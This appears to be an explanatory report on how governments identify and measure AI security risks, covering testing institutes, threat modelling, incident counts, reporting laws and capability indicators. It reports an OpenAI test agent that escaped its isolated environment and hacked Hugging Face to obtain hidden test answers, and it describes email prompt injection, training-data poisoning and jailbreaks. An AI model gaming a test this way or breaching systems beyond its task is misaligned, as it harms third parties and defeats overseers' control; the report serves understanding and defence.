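# How governments identify and assess AI security risks: indicators, verification tools and public capacity

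## What AI security risks are and which public bodies assess them

An AI security risk is the chance of serious harm because an AI system helps an attacker, acts harmfully by itself, or comes under attack. Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to assess such risks, mostly by testing the most capable models, called frontier models, shortly before or after companies release them. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Regulators, standards bodies and national cyber security agencies do other parts of the work.

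### Models, weights, agents and safeguards

A model is a very large mathematical function that a developer has fitted to data. These offices mostly test models that take in text and produce text. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Several of the strongest of these developers are Chinese.

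An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code runner or email. Testers call the software that connects the model to its tools a scaffold. How dangerous a model is depends on its scaffold as well as its weights, because the scaffold can change test results considerably. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40% over the best model with minimal scaffolding.

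Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help: refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of customers' accounts. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Filters and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they are not included when someone downloads a model. The trained refusals are included, but further training can remove them.

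### Three kinds of risk

Much government testing examines whether AI could help people break into computers or make chemical or biological weapons. In one AISI experiment, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than 4.7 times. For example, if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply that a little over half of the other group did. People who can write feasible instructions may still be unable to produce the virus, and AISI checked only a selection of AI-written protocols in a real laboratory.

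An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describe a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agent found an unexpected way out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

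Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cyber security professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word because the agent was pursuing its task, in his view by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He pointed out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Neither man disputes that no one at OpenAI wanted the break-in, which probably matters more for assessing risk than the choice of word.

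Attackers also target AI systems themselves. In agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line in white text telling the agent to forward all password-reset links to an outside address. A badly defended agent would do so. In poisoning, an attacker adds doctored examples to a model's training data. This could make a model that checks code for flaws pass any program containing a certain phrase and otherwise behave normally. An attacker who steals a model's weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring that surrounded it.

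A result on a test for one of these risks is little evidence about the others, because the attacker's role differs between tests. In a misuse test the attacker is the user, while in a hijacking test the user is innocent and the attacker is whoever wrote the email. OpenAI's test had no attacker outside the exercise. A high score would have shown that the model was good at exploiting software, but not whether the agent would stay inside the test environment while it worked.

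One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, as the US centre was then called, judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February that year. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Yet it appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models. An official who read only the hijacking result would have greatly underestimated the model's risks. In its full assessment, CAISI also cautioned that it had tried only jailbreaks written as prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards anyway.

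A model may also be able to do something without tending to do it. In AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, models' success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. At the end of that period, AISI had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

The risks are still connected. A hijacked agent can do more damage if its underlying model is good at hacking, and the agent that reached Hugging Face needed considerable skill to do so. A strong result on a cyber test is therefore a reason to run the other tests, but it can't replace them.

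### "Safety" and "security" in official usage

Engineers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm, but governments have used the terms less consistently. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment body that serves US intelligence agencies, sorts AI failures roughly as the engineers do. It classes user error, discrimination and gradual changes in the data as unintentional, and backdoors, poisoned data and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) as intentional.

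Britain's institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with both safety and security in its remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for it to evaluate: capabilities that could help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards and system security, and loss of human control. The effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

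On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

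That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, which included bias. Kyle replied ten days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the team had always had other priorities and that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. Critics were not persuaded. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned that a range of harms might now go unaddressed.

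I think the record shows that the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* oversimplifies the change by interpreting it to mean that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator.

In his written statement, Kyle also said that risks could come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Ten months later, AISI was still testing for self-replication and studying people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In British usage, "security" therefore refers to how serious a harm is and how closely it relates to national security or crime, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

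The American centre has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors. The examples do not include harm that an AI agent does unprompted, although the wording is broad enough to include it.

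The second change came in autumn 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The duties on the centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The draft guidance on "SI-driven uplift", which NIST has opened for comment until February 2027, is therefore about AI in the usual sense, not a hypothetical machine beyond human abilities.

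Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. Because institutes' names are translated and sometimes changed, a title is a weak clue to an institute's work, and the list of tests it runs is more informative.

### Who does the assessing

AISI is a research directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and studies safeguards, but it is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model.

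CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its independence has come into question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Some critics fear that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others expect the connection to make the centre more prominent.

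Several other countries have specialist institutes:

- **Japan** opened its AI Safety Institute in 2024 within a government technology agency. The Japan AI Safety Institute separates protecting AI from cyberattacks from the abuse of AI to carry them out, and proposes also evaluating how well organisations respond to AI incidents.
- **South Korea** placed its institute, also from 2024, in a state-funded electronics research centre.
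- **Singapore** gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. In a joint exercise with other institutes it led the tests of agents for data leaks and fraud.
- **Australia** announced its institute in November 2025 and has taken part in the same joint testing.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and so has legal powers that the testing institutes lack.

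National cyber agencies know about real attacks and have contacts in the organisations that suffer them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is the country's technical authority on cyber security, including that of AI. The role of its nearest US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has been less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the agency was absent from public discussion of the new White House group. Experts warned that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

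In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register. A national standards committee, TC260, writes technical requirements for those services. These requirements cover forbidden political content as well as data and model security, so their scope is much wider than that of AISI's work.

### From finding a risk to acting on it

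Public bodies follow roughly the same steps when they assess an AI security risk. Officials first identify the risk from incidents, research or the abilities of a new model. They might find, for example, that criminals could use AI agents to break into hospital networks. They then choose an indicator, a measurable quantity that serves as evidence, such as the share of steps in a simulated attack that an agent completes. They may also set a threshold, the value at which they will act. Next, they get access to the model, run the test, and judge what the result means for real hospitals, which have staff and defences that a simulation may leave out. If they act, they could warn hospitals or press the developer for stronger safeguards.

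In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen, and international warnings followed. AISI has also found that recent open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests. Defenders therefore have perhaps half a year before open-weight models offer similar abilities without the same safeguards.

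Tests of this kind measure risk, but a model's success is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that completes the attack can do so under the test conditions, whereas one that fails may have capabilities the testers did not elicit. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for example that the model a company offers to the public is the one that officials tested. An inspector might compare a digital fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers with one taken at the time of the test. A match would show that the files are the same, but not whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. Even a careful test of what a model can do is of little use if the company has since put a different version into service. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the leading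 models took place inside the companies that made them, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

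## How governments find AI security risks

Officials learn about AI security risks by working out how an attacker would proceed (threat modelling), consulting catalogues of known attacks, counting incidents, hearing from developers and watching new releases. Incident counts describe harm that has already happened, while threat models and developers' warnings can alert officials before an attack but are harder to check.

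### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means writing down who might attack, what they want and each step they would have to take, then looking for the step that currently stops them. The risk rises if AI removes that obstacle, but may hardly change if AI only helps with a step that was already easy.

Suppose a government is worried that a ransomware gang, which encrypts an organisation's files and demands money to unlock them, will use AI to attack a hospital. It needs to check whether a gang is the right actor to focus on. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traced three-quarters of a year's attacks on critical infrastructure, including hospitals, to hostile states. A state already employs trained hackers, so the skill that a model supplies probably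 matters less to it than to a gang. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, also lists insiders as actors, including staff who mean no harm but use AI tools without permission.

The gang wants a ransom, so it has to stop the hospital working or threaten to publish patients' records. It may not need to enter the hospital's own network. In 2024 the NCSC highlighted a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, that had a significant impact on citizens. A test that simulated only the hospital would miss an attack through a supplier.

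The modeller then lists the steps, the likely obstacle at each one, and a question that a test could answer:

| Step | What slows the gang now | Question for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | Searching many organisations for a stolen password that still works or a machine with a known flaw | How many of 50 simulated organisations can the agent enter in a day, and at what cost? |
| Take over the network | Hours or days of work by an experienced intruder | Starting from one nurse's login, how often does the agent gain administrator rights without human help? |
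| Cause the damage | Finding the backups and disabling them before anyone notices | Does the agent find the backups, and does ordinary monitoring raise an alarm first? |
| Get paid | Negotiating and laundering the money | Mostly a question for the police |

Testers can check whether AI removes an obstacle by asking people of similar skill to attempt the same step of an attack, some with the model and some with only the tools that gangs already have. If neither group can take over the network, the model has not removed that obstacle.

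A software tester can build the simulation but may not know which steps gangs find hard. Intelligence and cyber agencies are more likely to know. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that the agency's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources.

Recent attacks suggest that attackers are often limited more by labour than by knowledge. In November 2026 the NCSC found that the AI tools in use gave attackers only capabilities that a typical attacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the tools were quicker, more exhaustive and cheap to run at scale. A tester who recorded only new capabilities would have found little to report, which is why the questions above cover numbers and cost. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that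 future tools might be stealthier.

British analysts use a standard scale to attach probabilities to their forecasts, on which "almost certain" means at least 95% and "realistic possibility" means 40–50%. In an assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. By November 2026 it was forecasting AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, possibly with AI-powered ransomware, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). Such forecasts help officials decide what to test first, but they do not measure how much any particular model helps attackers.

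Threat modelling also misses whatever the modellers fail to imagine. A threat model that assumes a human attacker would miss the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agent. To cover such cases, modellers have to list the AI system itself as a possible actor.

### Catalogues of attacks and risks

Catalogues of attacks that others have carried out or demonstrated partly make up for the limits of testers' imagination. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a public catalogue called ATLAS. It is a grid in which each column lists techniques for achieving one of an attacker's aims, such as gaining access or stealing data, and the columns follow the stages of an attack. MITRE also publishes case studies. NCSC-IE recommends ATLAS for identifying threats and testing AI systems' resilience. For example, someone testing an agent that reads a hospital's email could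 go down each column and check whether the agent's set-up would allow each technique.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines terms and sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and controls. These distinctions affect how to test a model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will cause errors, whereas an ordinary customer can only send inputs and study the replies. A test limited to the customer's methods may therefore underestimate the danger to an open-weight model.

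China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, groups risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. The risks it covers range from poisoned training data to loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

ATLAS is of limited use for the ransomware example because it deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, and in that example the attackers use AI to carry out the attack. NIST's taxonomy includes misuse, but mostly as the result of an attack on a model's safeguards. China's framework covers misuse more directly, but in terms too general to serve as a test. More importantly, none of the three measures how often attacks happen, so a technique that one researcher demonstrated once may be listed beside one that criminals use every day. New attacks are also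 missing until someone finds and describes them, so checking a system against every listed attack does not guarantee that it is safe.

### Incident and crime data

In autumn 2026, agencies in several countries reported more attacks. Japan's figures are the most detailed. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 incidents a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily average rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October.

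These reports cover unauthorised access whether or not the attacker used AI. Nippon.com writes only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI. One attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, so the number of reports may exceed the number of attacks. However, the data exclude financial and telecommunications firms. The widely quoted total of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts some people more than once.

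In Britain, the NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Six days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry. Neither the NCSC's statement nor Burnham's, as reported, included the number of attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether November's total was in the tens or the thousands.

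The American warnings gave no totals either. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI named neither the attackers nor the US agencies they had targeted, according to Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said only that it responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

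Counts like these lag behind events because a victim has to notice the intrusion before any reporting deadline starts, and an agency then has to collect enough cases to see a pattern. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later, the agency said the "marked rise" had begun in September. An official relying on incident data alone would have seen nothing unusual for about two months.

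The counts leave out many attacks because some victims do not notice them, some keep quiet to protect their reputation, and some have no duty to report. Japan's figures, for example, would not include an attack that stopped a factory without exposing personal data.

AI's role in an attack is harder to establish than the attack itself. Investigators see network traffic and the files an intruder leaves behind, but rarely the instructions the intruder gave to a model. A fast, persistent attack could come from an AI agent or from an ordinary automated script. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, no company has a record of the session. Stolen or resold access to a closed model leaves records, but under the wrong customer's name. The best evidence is often the recognisable traces of a particular tool, but attackers can change those traces. Technical faults can also be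 mistaken for attacks. After widespread technology outages in the US that autumn, officials attributed most of them to such faults.

Even so, Japanese, British and American agencies all described a rise at about the same time, and the British and American agencies linked it to the same kind of tool. These reports are fairly strong evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks happened only because of AI.

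### What developers must report

Developers that run models on their own servers can see some things that investigators cannot, including prompts and the accounts that sent them. European and Californian laws now require some developers to report certain incidents. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
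| EU code of practice | Developers that signed its safety and security chapter | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment | National market surveillance authorities | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not yet in practice: the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
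| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |

The code's deadlines show how a developer can meet the vaguer duty in Article 55. They start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a gang used a closed model to attack a hospital, the developer might find out from its own logs or from the police, but the developer of an open-weight model might never find out.

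California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

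The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it probably falls outside California's definition unless the deception clause applies. The EU code's definition is wider and includes cyberattacks, but the Act exempts much research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Even with both laws in force, a government could therefore depend on OpenAI to report that case voluntarily. These duties also mostly exclude near misses, in which a model almost causes harm.

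Victims of an attack report it under other rules. For example, the EU's cyber security directive, NIS2, requires hospitals and other essential services to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Ireland had not yet written the directive into national law when NCSC-IE published its assessment.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

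Some of the most valuable disclosures concern AI abilities that have not yet harmed anyone. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

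On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate paper on a theoretical quantum-computer attack against post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The NCSC concluded that the paper posed no threat to the new standards and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

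On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, but did not make clear whether it meant the same research. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. But in a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

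The two American messages are compatible. A weakness that nobody can use widely yet can still be a good reason to hurry, because replacing cryptography across a large network takes years and a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December when he said the discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the paper of 30 November. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he would not name the algorithms. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

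Whitehouse's answers cover separate questions, and checking them takes different experts. A state needs cryptanalysts, mathematicians who specialise in breaking codes, to establish that a weakness is real. They can check the argument line by line, or try the attack on a version of the algorithm with much shorter keys and estimate how much computing power it would need against full-length keys. Engineers then have to find out which banks, phones or military systems use the algorithm, and intelligence analysts have to judge who has the resources to carry out the attack. All of them need security clearance, because a careless check could leak the method.

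Few states have all these people. Britain does, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, which has broken codes for a century. Yet even Britain heard of the discovery from Washington, not from the companies. A country without its own cryptanalysts would have to trust an ally or hire academics and get them security clearances quickly. An AI testing institute staffed mainly by software engineers and biologists could not assess such a discovery alone.

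Whitehouse did not explain publicly how the NCSC confirmed the finding, so outsiders are relying on the word of two governments and two companies. That is better than relying on the companies alone, particularly since the NCSC was not accepting every warning and had dismissed a different cryptographic concern days earlier.

A mathematical weakness is easier to check than most claims about AI because experts can examine it without access to the model that found it. But officials would need access to the model to test whether it could find more weaknesses.

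### Watching new releases

Officials also watch for new models and tools, because these can change attackers' capabilities before any incident appears. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. One reason, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, is that models that efficiently find software flaws help both the developers who fix them and the attackers who exploit them.

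AI's effect on defenders was visible before attacks rose. By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. Patch counts can serve as an early sign of what models can do, but they are an ambiguous measure of risk because attackers can no longer use a fixed flaw against anyone who installs the update.

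Officials who watch for new releases miss models that companies have built but not released, like those behind the cryptography findings. They can also miss a release that contains no new model. ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing networks' defences, came out in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August at the latest, but the FBI didn't issue its first alert about it until 13 November.

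By then it was too late to withdraw the tool. The code-sharing site GitHub had removed ARTEX on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that a count running to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers. It still suggests that officials have only weeks to act on a tool like this and need to follow the software that uses AI models as closely as the models themselves.

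## Choosing indicators and thresholds

Once officials have identified a risk, they choose indicators and thresholds for it. They need indicators because nobody can directly measure, for example, the chance that a ransomware gang will use AI to shut down a hospital next year. Officials can measure how often an AI agent takes over a simulated network, how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards, or how much computing power a developer used in training, though each of these indicators misses part of the risk.

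### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator should track the harm. The share of steps that an agent completes in a simulated attack does this better than its score on a computer security quiz. A quiz is easy to run, but a model can explain what a backup server does without being able to find one on a hospital's network and disable it.

An indicator should also change before the harm occurs, which counts of attacks cannot do. On 7 October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its *Data Insights* series that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. By the end of November, British and Japanese agencies had reported steep rises in attacks, though mostly on organisations rather than individuals.

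Officials also need to be able to repeat the measurement in the same way. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that, for its trend figures, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). This makes models comparable but understates what they can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

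A test also becomes less useful once every new model scores close to the maximum, because the scores can no longer show which model is more dangerous. When researchers published MMLU, a broad exam for language models, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. By 2025 a leading model scored 90.2%, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93% because some questions contain errors.

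Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code and solve problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three Claude models with almost identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became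 considerably more capable. Kaplan warned that such a limit might encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

These criteria can conflict. For example, keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

### The main families of indicators

Capability indicators measure what a model can do, and resistance indicators measure how well a system withstands attack. Exposure indicators cover who uses the system and what the system is permitted to do. Input indicators measure the resources used to make the model.

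| Family | Indicator | What it measures | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success rate by human skill level | Whether a model can do work that normally needs a novice, a professional or an expert | Tasks graded by difficulty, with repeated attempts | Neat, self-contained tasks are easier than real attacks; poor tools lower the score |
| Capability | Time horizon | The length of task a model completes at a stated success rate | Experts' completion times, and results on tasks of many lengths | Long tasks are scarce, and experts' speeds vary |
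| Capability | Cost per success | What an attacker would pay for one working result | The cost of every attempt, including failures | Prices change quickly, and the figure omits the attacker's other costs |
| Capability | Uplift to novices | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | A trial with two comparable groups | Trials are slow, and volunteers may try less hard than attackers |
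| Resistance | Attack success rate | The share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal | A set of attacks and a clear definition of success | Old attacks give reassuring results; real attackers adapt |
| Resistance | Expert hours needed to find a jailbreak | The effort it takes to defeat the safeguards | Skilled testers and a record of their time | Once someone publishes the jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes |
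| Exposure | Users and permissions | Who could suffer, and how much damage a failure could do | Lists of systems, users and access rights | Staff may use tools that nobody has recorded |
| Inputs | Training compute | The number of calculations used to train a model | The developer's records | Better methods produce more capable models from the same computing power |

A single average score can hide the result that matters most. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. A model that solved all but the expert tasks would score 89%. A later model that solved those too would score only 11 points higher, but it might be the first that could replace a gang's best hacker. Officials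 should therefore ask for the score at each level.

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, one success costs about $283. Researchers at Epoch AI started with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. They used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to turn these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but would still have to get victims to click on something and then make money from the access.

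Two hospitals could run the same agent and face very different risks. If one lets the agent read appointment requests and the other lets it reset passwords, a hijacking attack that works 2% of the time is a nuisance at the first and perhaps the start of a ransomware attack at the second. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that people were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets, so exposure can grow even when the models do not change.

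### How to calculate a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the time-horizon method that AISI applies to cyber tasks. Testers estimate how long an expert would need for each task in a set. They run the model on every task, usually several times, and record whether it succeeds.

Success tends to become rarer as tasks get longer. Testers describe the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0% and 100%. If *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes an expert *t* minutes, the curve is

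ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *a* means a more capable model, and a higher *b* means that its success rate falls more steeply as tasks lengthen. A computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

At a 50% chance of success the odds are one to one, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. So *a* = *b* ln *t*, which gives the 50% time horizon:

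*h*<sub>50</sub> = *e*<sup>*a*/*b*</sup>

At 80% the odds are four to one, and the same steps give a shorter horizon:

*h*<sub>80</sub> = *h*<sub>50</sub> / 4<sup>1/*b*</sup>

If *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the model would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 67% for a one-hour task, 33% for a four-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Someone could accurately report its horizon as half an hour (at 80% success) or two hours (at 50%), so a reported horizon needs to include the success rate.

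The right success-rate threshold depends on the attacker. A gang that can retry easily may accept a 20% success rate, because five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success. The real chance would be lower, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. An intruder whose first failure would alert the hospital needs a much more reliable model.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and to tasks similar to those in AISI's test set.

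### How fast cyber time horizons are growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured at an 80% success rate since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were substantially above both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

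If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> in a year. The table applies both estimates to a starting horizon of 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

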